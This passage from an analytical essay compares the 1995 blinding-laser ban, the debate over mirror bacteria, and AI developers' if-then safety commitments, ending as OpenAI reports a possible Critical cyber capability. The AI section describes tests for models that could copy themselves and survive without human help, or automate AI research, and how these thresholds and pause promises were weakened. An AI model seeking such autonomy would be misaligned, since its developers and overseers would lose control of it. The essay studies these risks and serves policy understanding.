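Meyer set this dispute aside in August, together with the broader one about consensus, so that other work could continue. Meyer also warned that the 2027 conference might have to put some of the measures into effect at once. If it only started another process, states might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032. They would then get the scientific body ten years after deciding to develop one. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, feared that the whole process could collapse without agreement. Some delegates have privately wondered whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

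The working group's tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Member states are due to set the dates of the 2027 conference at their annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December. Even a complete agreement in December would only produce recommendations to that conference.

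### Warnings without a recipient

The Trieste participants suggested that a temporary working group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists take a closer look at AI-enabled protein design. But the treaty had no body with the authority to set one up. In February 2026 states were still arguing about whether a review conference, an annual meeting or the mechanism's chair should be able to create such groups. They provisionally agreed on the relevant paragraph only on 20 August, thirty months after the Trieste suggestion.

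Science academies already do horizon scanning, and UNIDIR describes a RAND index that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk to flag the dangerous ones early. But no official is responsible for receiving such findings on behalf of the treaty and deciding what should follow. The OPCW's scientists, by contrast, report to its Director-General. States may still do nothing, as they did for years about the Novichok agents, but under the biological treaty a warning may not even reach the agenda.

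The proposed mechanism would fill part of this gap by giving scientists a regular way to report. It would be strictly advisory, as UNIDIR's speakers recommended, so states would not have to respond to its findings.

A country with capable biosecurity agencies could use the Trieste report to tighten its checks on orders for synthetic DNA without waiting for the treaty's members to agree. Many countries are poorly placed to do so. Forman and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of research that could be turned to serious harm. An engineered disease released in one of these countries could cross borders long before the treaty's next review conference.

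## Banning a capability in advance: blinding lasers and mirror bacteria

The chemical and biological weapons conventions ban things according to why people hold them, which leaves a gap. A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical microbe whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. A state that made one as a weapon would break the biological weapons convention, but a scientist who made one out of curiosity probably would not, even though some biologists think its escape could kill people, animals and plants across the world.

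To close such a gap, people have to ban the specific capability. Governments did this in 1995 with lasers designed to blind soldiers, and since December 2024 a group of scientists has been asking for the same with mirror bacteria. In both cases, supporters of a ban reasoned from what they already knew about eyes or cells and did not propose waiting for a test result.

### Lasers that blind

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets. If the beam enters an eye, it can destroy parts of the retina, and the loss of sight is usually permanent. Experts had discussed laser weapons before states concluded the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons, participants disagreed about whether anybody would build such lasers, and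 there was no significant support for a ban.

Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. Most governments knew nothing of the research and thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an insider's account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC began reading military journals, found articles about lasers meant to blind, and held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991.

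At the first meeting, laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make such weapons on any scale, and whether the beams would blind most of the people they hit. The second meeting examined the physics and medicine. The experts didn't need evidence from a war, because they could combine what engineers knew about the beams with what doctors knew about retinas. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that dazzles people at one distance will blind them at a shorter one. Some battlefield lasers of the time could probably blind the naked eye at several hundred metres or even a kilometre, and a person looking through binoculars at several kilometres.

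Opponents mostly argued that a blinded soldier was better off than a dead one, and that blindness was no worse than other war wounds. At the third meeting, surgeons and psychiatrists therefore compared blindness with other war injuries. At the fourth, six scientists and 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding lasers, but the great majority favoured a new treaty rule.

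Very little happened then, because a few governments wanted blinding lasers and most others were indifferent. France asked in 1993 for a conference to review the 1980 convention so that the rules on landmines could be tightened, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for a new protocol.

Two products ended the indifference. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its major uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was officially for use against optical equipment but could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer tell themselves that the weapons were far off.

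### The change in the American position

In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", as quoted in Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten active or dormant American laser programmes. The Pentagon began a high-level review, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July in favour of a ban.

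On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" to unenhanced vision. It added that other lasers were vital to its forces. The negotiators then based the protocol's main article on the Pentagon's phrase, so the treaty bans roughly what the United States, the most reluctant government, had just decided to give up.

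Delegates spent four half-days negotiating the ban on blinding lasers. They had the most trouble with the word "specifically" in the article prohibiting their use. The Americans said it covered a laser for which blinding was only one function, while the French took it to mean "exclusively" and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded delegates to spell the meaning out. The protocol of 13 October 1995 therefore prohibits the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". It also prohibits giving or selling such lasers to anyone.

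The protocol lets armies keep their rangefinders and target markers even if these sometimes blind people, as long as they take feasible precautions. Armies may also dazzle an enemy temporarily and use lasers against optical equipment. This last exception makes little sense for binoculars, because the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and destroys the eye behind them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental. The protocol also doesn't forbid states to make or stockpile blinding laser weapons. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

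Delegates also argued about how to define blindness. Some insisted on a number so that they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule, but the only recognised scale measured how blurred a person's vision was. An eye specialist explained that this scale suited cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. The delegates kept the number (vision below 20/200, where 20/200 means seeing at 20 feet what most people see at 200) and added a verbal description. The threshold was therefore partly a figure that everyone knew was unsuitable, but this has not obviously weakened the protocol, because the ban applies to what a weapon is designed to do.

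### Why it succeeded

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. In a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first time since states prohibited exploding bullets in 1868 that a weapon had been banned before its deployment on the battlefield. The United Nations record of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists 109 parties.

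Saying that blinding lasers were banned before deployment slightly overstates how early the ban came. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s, and Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that an American soldier lost the sight of an eye in the 1991 Gulf War after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims. States banned the weapons just before mass production, nine years after Sweden and Switzerland had asked them to.

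States could still act then because the ban required them to give up little. It removed one narrow class of weapon, which no army yet depended on, and did not restrict ordinary military lasers. The same conference failed to agree on landmines, which armies already used in large numbers. A rule about landmines would have changed what soldiers did every day. The harm from blinding lasers was also easy to foresee and picture. The cover of the ICRC's brochure showed a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

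Early signs of compliance were good. The Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle-mounted laser program on 5 October 1995, the day delegates settled the text, and Norinco had apparently withdrawn its product. But Doswald-Beck, who reported these signs, had worked for the ban and was writing less than a year later. The treaty also has no inspections, so outsiders have few ways to check compliance.

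### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property chemists call chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms in the same order, but neither can take the other's place. Life uses one form of each of its main building blocks. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA of right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

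Evolution could not produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, but scientists might. They have already made mirror proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and one laboratory has made parts of a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that several companies sell short strands of mirror DNA. Drug researchers like mirror molecules because the body is slow to break them down. Other biologists are trying, so far without success, to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. A method that worked for ordinary parts might also work for mirror ones.

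In December 2024, 38 scientists, including immunologists, ecologists, biosecurity specialists and Nobel laureates, published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the group at first doubted that the danger was serious. Their change of mind is some evidence that it is, because several of them were arguing against their own research plans.

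No mirror bacterium exists, so researchers inferred the risks from how cells work. An immune system recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many of its own molecules would not fit those of a mirror microbe. Experiments on single mirror proteins support this. The proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to recognise an intruder, and they do not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and healthy people normally clear them. A mirror bacterium that the body couldn't clear might multiply until it killed its host. Outdoors, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

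Mirror bacteria might struggle to find food, because much of what bacteria eat is also left- or right-handed. Adamala and colleagues reply that some common bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, and that nature and the bodies of animals contain enough of these nutrients to sustain mirror bacteria. They conclude that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they give no probability.

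"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," a 2024 paper in Science, recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to support it. It also recommended that nobody be allowed to make a complete set of mirror genes, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, and suggested monitoring purchases of certain mirror chemicals. It recommended no new restrictions on mirror drugs or on most synthetic cell research. The paper argued that built-in safeguards would not be enough, because a mirror bacterium designed to live only in a laboratory might still escape through mutation or human error, and other people could copy the method without the safeguards.

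### How far off it is

Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least 10 years away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes Jack Szostak, one of Adamala's co-authors, as thinking it "probably quite some ways off". Glickstein and colleagues put it 10 to 30 years away in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which RAND published in November 2026.

For two years, the lower figure has stayed at ten years. Perhaps nothing important happened in that time, or perhaps "ten years" is a round number that means "not soon". Either way, it is too imprecise to base a timetable on. The Congressional Research Service adds that AI tools for designing DNA and RNA may lower some of the technical hurdles, which makes the estimate even less certain.

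Waiting for a clearer sign is also a problem. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the usual policy of watching a technology and managing its harms as they appear "does not apply", because once one laboratory has a living mirror organism, the knowledge of how to copy and modify it could spread quickly. If this is right, a trigger set at the first mirror cell would give hardly any warning, so it would have to be set at some earlier step.

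### Two years of meetings

Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025 and, according to The Debrief, agreed that self-regulation by scientists would not be enough. A meeting in Manchester followed in September. At the end of that month, the US National Academies held a workshop in Washington at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit advised by eleven of the 38 authors.

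Alta Charo, a law professor, told the Washington workshop that a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, had drafted a report calling for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Charo added that nobody would have the power to enforce the moratorium. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged the risks of mirror molecules to be low and those of self-replicating mirror life to be "extraordinarily high", and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

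The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) reviewed a neighbouring field and treated mirror biochemistry as an adjacent subject. It concluded that synthetic cells do not generally bring fundamentally new categories of risk. That may well be right for ordinary synthetic cells, but some of the work needed to make a mirror cell is synthetic-cell research, and a regulator who looked at each field separately could approve every step towards making one.

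*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism as of July 2026, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The RAND guide of November 2026 is meant for policymakers who may be new to the idea. Agreement among specialists that nobody should make a mirror organism has come much faster than any binding rule.

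### Where to stop

Almost everyone in the published debate accepts that mirror molecules are useful and mostly safe, and very few people defend making a mirror bacterium. The disagreement is about research that falls between the two.

*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) called the *Science* warning "strong but incomplete". Two of its five authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed that warning. The paper raised the concern that some readers would take the warning to permit every step except the last, and others to forbid anything that might help, which could include most of biochemistry. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the warning did list two things to forbid and several to leave alone. But there is a wide gap between a single mirror protein and a complete set of them.

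Evans and colleagues wanted a line that a scientist could not cross without noticing. They modeled it on gene editing, where researchers have for about fifty years distinguished changes to a patient's own cells from changes that children inherit. They listed five candidates for such a line.

| Where research would stop | The case for stopping there | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome made from scratch | Work on a mirror ribosome would almost certainly start here | It would also block useful research on ordinary proteins |
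| A mirror ribosome | No viable mirror cell is possible without one, and a crossing would be obvious | It could help to make longer-lasting drugs |
| Mirror machinery inside a membrane or cell wall | Nothing without an enclosure is a cell | By then the next step might be hard to stop |
| A mirror cell that cannot reproduce | Uncontrolled growth is the main danger | Few scientists would want to go so far and no further |
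| A mirror cell that cannot live outside the laboratory | It could not spread if it escaped | It relies on safeguards that others could remove |

They endorsed none of these outright, but suggested that the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now. Some participants in the Washington workshop also leaned toward this view. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Andrew Ellington said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it might open a path to self-replication, but Joel Schneider thought that significant technical hurdles could remain even after one was made.

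In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist replying to Evans and colleagues thought that such stopping points would work only for people who obey them. Someone seeking to cause a catastrophe could not do all the basic research alone, the scientist reasoned, but could finish work that honest laboratories had nearly completed. The scientist therefore wanted research to stop far enough short that no such person could finish it, even if that meant losing some good medicine. In *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva organisation that tries to anticipate scientific change, preferred clear and narrow red lines to sweeping rules meant to cover every danger.

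The RAND scientist has the better argument about malicious users. But how much medicine is lost depends on the width of the gap, and the reply included no estimate of that loss.

### Doubts about the danger

Some scientists think the warning goes further than the evidence supports. Karl Thompson told the Washington workshop that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and Romy Chakraborty said it was premature to decide on measures to reduce the risk. Lynn Rothschild pointed to the fossil record, which is full of organisms that failed. Biologists know bacteria mainly from the ones that survived, so they may overrate the chances of a new kind that has never had to compete. Adamala and colleagues answer that a mirror bacterium would be about as hardy as the ordinary strain its makers copied. This answer addresses the bacterium's internal workings better than its competition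 for food.

Charo gave gene editing as a cautionary example. American intelligence agencies listed it among weapons of mass destruction in their 2016 threat assessment, later downgraded it to a technology to watch, and eventually stopped mentioning it. Participants in GESDA's debate also asked who was funding the warnings, since much of the recent campaigning has links to philanthropies concerned with human extinction. The question is fair, but public agencies with no such concern paid for the early research, and the source of funding does not determine how an immune system would respond to mirror bacteria.

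### Reasoning from mechanisms

In both cases, people predicted the harm from a chain of known causes instead of measuring it. For the laser, the chain was short, because the beam only had to reach the eye and burn the retina. Researchers had studied both steps, and working devices existed. The chain for mirror bacteria is much longer. Somebody would have to build the cell, which would then have to find food, enter a body, escape the immune system, multiply, spread and survive competition with ordinary microbes. Ordinary viruses almost certainly could not infect it, because they depend on molecular machinery of the opposite handedness. It is much less certain that the cell could spread through the world's ecosystems.

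A weaker inference can still justify a ban if the ban is cheap enough. Let *p* be the probability that the forbidden step leads to the harm, *H* the size of the harm and *B* the benefits lost by forbidding it. On a simple weighing of expected costs, a ban is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits of mirror bacteria are a thousandth as large as the harm they could cause. A ban then makes sense if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. A ban could also start earlier, at the mirror ribosome. If the ribosome's benefits are ten times as large as those of the bacteria, and only one ribosome programme in five would ever lead to a living cell, this earlier ban makes sense only if the chance of disaster from that cell is above 5%. People who agree on the biology could therefore firmly support a ban on the cell and still disagree about the ribosome.

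Under this formula, if *H* is the end of most complex life, almost any *p* above zero justifies almost any ban, including one on ordinary biochemistry. So it matters a great deal whether *p* is based on experiments or only on the difficulty of proving that the harm can't happen.

Scientists can test parts of the chain without making a mirror cell. Workshop participants suggested exposing animals or small lab-grown tissues to agreed mirror components and watching the immune response. Adamala and colleagues also support such studies, provided that nobody makes the key precursors. No safe experiment can show how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in a forest or an ocean, since that would require releasing one.

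Adamala and colleagues said they would reconsider if compelling evidence of safety emerged, but they did not specify what would count. Charo had seen the same omission in the debate over inherited gene editing, where the organisers of a 2015 summit advised waiting for a "societal consensus" that they never defined. Charo considered a moratorium without criteria for ending it to be, in effect, a prohibition. Many of the scientists involved would accept a prohibition on making whole mirror cells, but a pause on mirror ribosomes is harder to defend without a list of the experiments that could end it.

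## If-then commitments and the AI companies' thresholds

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria asked everyone to stop well short of a living cell. Frontier AI developers have mostly kept building more capable models instead, while promising to add stricter safeguards if a test finds a certain dangerous ability, and to wait if those safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic (2023) was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited the underlying idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, now METR. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained it at length in a 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

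### One commitment written out

In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model's ability to act as an expert weapons adviser, coaching a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that would do catastrophic damage. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this coaching. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

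In the ideal test, researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant training, give them basic equipment, some money and the model, and see whether they made and released the weapon more often than a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described cheaper substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless microbe. A human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat program, which would show where novices most need help and supply questions to put to real models. The cheapest substitute would be to ask a model questions about chemistry and biology.

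In 2024 companies relied mostly on such question tests. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through making a weapon, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can, because the real task is much harder. The tests therefore lose most of their value once models start to pass them.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) anticipated this problem and proposed that developers also define "limit evals", the hardest tests they could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could then rule out the danger, and the developer should act as though it might well be real.

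The same paper suggested six abilities that might deserve a trigger. Besides coaching novices, they included helping a state with moderate resources to build far more damaging weapons, making persuasion much cheaper per vote changed, and automating AI research. Karnofsky looked for abilities that might emerge fairly soon and carried a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also required that the safeguards be difficult, because a company should take any easy measure that would remove a risk as soon as the risk looks plausible. He excluded some dangers because society could adapt in time. If AI made fraud easier, for example, early losses might push banks to improve their defences before the damage grew too large.

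Karnofsky presented if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who expect them much later or never, because the first group expects it to bring important safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. A company can also plan around the commitment by estimating when a dangerous capability will arrive and hiring security staff in time, and governments can see how the commitment works before they write it into law.

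This compromise is fragile, because a sceptic may sign the promise because it seems to require almost nothing of them. Once a test comes back positive, the promise requires them to act, so they have a reason to dispute the test, and tests this indirect are easy to dispute.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic modelled its policy loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, where more dangerous microbes require stricter precautions. Its AI safety level 1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because it could give some information about weapons but posed no significant danger beyond that of a search engine. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of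 tasks meant to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Each level came with two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures, mostly protection against theft of the weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model, had to be ready before anyone used it. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready.

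As a safety margin, Anthropic also promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach a model's level of ability without better training techniques. If a company doubles its computing power and a new technique makes each unit twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through results such as a model's error in predicting unseen text.

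Anthropic aimed to set the trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. A model that falls just short of the trigger in one test may have almost four times as much effective compute by the next test. That would be about two thirds of the dangerous level, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. Because fine-tuning and added tools can make a finished model more capable with little extra computing power, Anthropic also promised to test every three months.

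An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year, a rate at which growth by a factor of 1.5 takes a little over two months. That is very little time to invent new safeguards, but under the 2023 policy it only had to cover the testing, because Anthropic would stop training if a test reached the trigger before the safeguards were ready. Stopping would keep its own models from getting closer to the danger, but Anthropic had no power over its rivals' models.

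During the pause, staff would first check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, they would write a better test and amend the policy before training resumed. If the model was close to the next level, training would wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put the containment measures for it in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

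Anthropic deliberately left levels 4 and above undefined. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover microbes that already exist, these levels would cover systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic expected that detailed rules for them would almost certainly not last. Instead, it promised to define the tests for each level before it trained models at the level below.

Anthropic changed some of these numbers after only a year. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because staff had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because it judged that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. METR estimates that the time horizon of models since 2023 has doubled every 4.3 months. At that rate, it grows 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. The fourfold compute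 rule still applied, so a large jump would bring a test forward, but slower improvements could go untested for longer.

In exchange, Anthropic took on a heavier burden of proof. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required staff to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

### The levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

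OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two capability levels, which OpenAI applies in three areas. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole laboratory process without human help |
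| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research, for instance by cutting the time between generations of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

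At the High level, OpenAI must protect a model's weights during development. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At the Critical level, the safeguards must work during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Until the company has specified what safeguards would be good enough, it must halt further development.

OpenAI runs automated tests before each major release and decides beforehand which scores will suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can check the result with slower studies, such as laboratory trials. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may act without the group, although the board can reverse the decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members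 for one-year terms.

OpenAI announced the new version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, and a critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, soon followed. The critique welcomed the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That omission is a serious weakness. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and lists kinds of evidence that could help show this, but it doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

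Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds called critical capability levels. Karnofsky quotes one of them, the ability to significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Early-warning tests were to alert the company before a model reached such a level. If a model reached the warning point before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its release or further development, or take additional steps such as more precise tests. More precise tests are reasonable when the original test was crude, but this option also lets a company respond to a warning by testing again instead of pausing. In this first version, the company would choose safeguards case by case, and it planned to match particular safeguards to particular levels in a later version.

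### The Seoul pledges and the problem of rivals

Around the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies announced they would establish frameworks in a similar spirit before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Two months before that deadline, Karnofsky could name only three companies with relatively detailed frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three had published theirs by mid-2024. In its progress report for Paris, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the framework it had published in 2023. Other companies followed, including Meta, and OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when choosing which dangers to track in the second version of its own.

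The Seoul pledges were voluntary, so each company still had to decide what it would do if a rival released a dangerous model without proper safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI said that if it could rigorously confirm such a release, it might lower its own safeguard requirements in the relevant area. It would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

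These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they let whichever company is least careful influence everyone else's standards. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet after a rival's release, because once one dangerous model is widely available, each additional one may add little to the total danger.

Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023. It wrote in a footnote that another company's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model from Anthropic acceptable, and that counting rivals' models as part of the normal level of risk could lead to a race to the bottom. But it said it might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

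### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had amended it four times by July. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

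Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can be much more demanding than its own plans. For example, one threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. For such models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to help policymakers prepare. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects that this would require security close to the second-highest level on a scale devised by RAND.

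Two kinds of public document replace the fixed levels. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals and promises to grade its progress openly, though it stresses that the goals are not hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it describes its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

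The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development can continue. If their case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at other times.

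Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving such highly capable models. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same kind of strong argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

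This conditional promise usefully gives rivals a reason to improve their safeguards and to prove that they have. But neither situation covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to.

### Anthropic's reasons

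Anthropic (2026) listed several successes in its announcement. The old policy had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and its level 3 safeguards had proved affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents.

But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly had not happened. One reason was what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky had foreseen this problem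 with easy tests, but the limit evals he proposed as a remedy would also be slow and costly to run.

Anthropic's second reason was that governments had prioritized competitiveness and growth, and discussion of AI safety had made little headway at the US federal level. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protecting weights from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

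### Was a promise dropped as it came due?

The record partly supports the charge that Anthropic abandoned its promise when it was about to become expensive. In 2023 the company recognised that higher levels might require research breakthroughs. Its answer then was to pause, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. In March 2025 it withdrew the promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below, explaining that thresholds do not naturally come in neat groups. It put level 3 safeguards into use two months later. By then it had described abilities that would call for level 4 safeguards but had said very little about what those safeguards would be. They were still largely undefined in February 2026, when it gave up the unconditional promise to pause.

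Ambiguous tests are the weakest of Anthropic's three reasons for doing so. The 2025 policy already required the company to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show the model was safe, so ambiguity did not prevent Anthropic from keeping its promise, though it did make it harder to persuade other people.

The argument about rivals is stronger. Anthropic argues that if it stopped and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on how quickly rivals would take Anthropic's place and how much its progress pushes them to go faster. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so there is no direct experience to settle this.

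Anthropic could also have taken an easier way out by defining level 4 so loosely that it was sure to comply, and then claiming to have kept its word. It considered this but decided it would undermine the purpose of the policy. Under the new version, outsiders can at least compare what the company plans with what it thinks the danger requires. But Anthropic's board can change the policy again after consulting the trust, and if the company misses a roadmap goal, its main obligation is to say so.

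### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI had also postponed its hardest rules. As of April 2025, it had not specified safeguards for any Critical capability and expected to update its framework before a model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, one of the company's upcoming models, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

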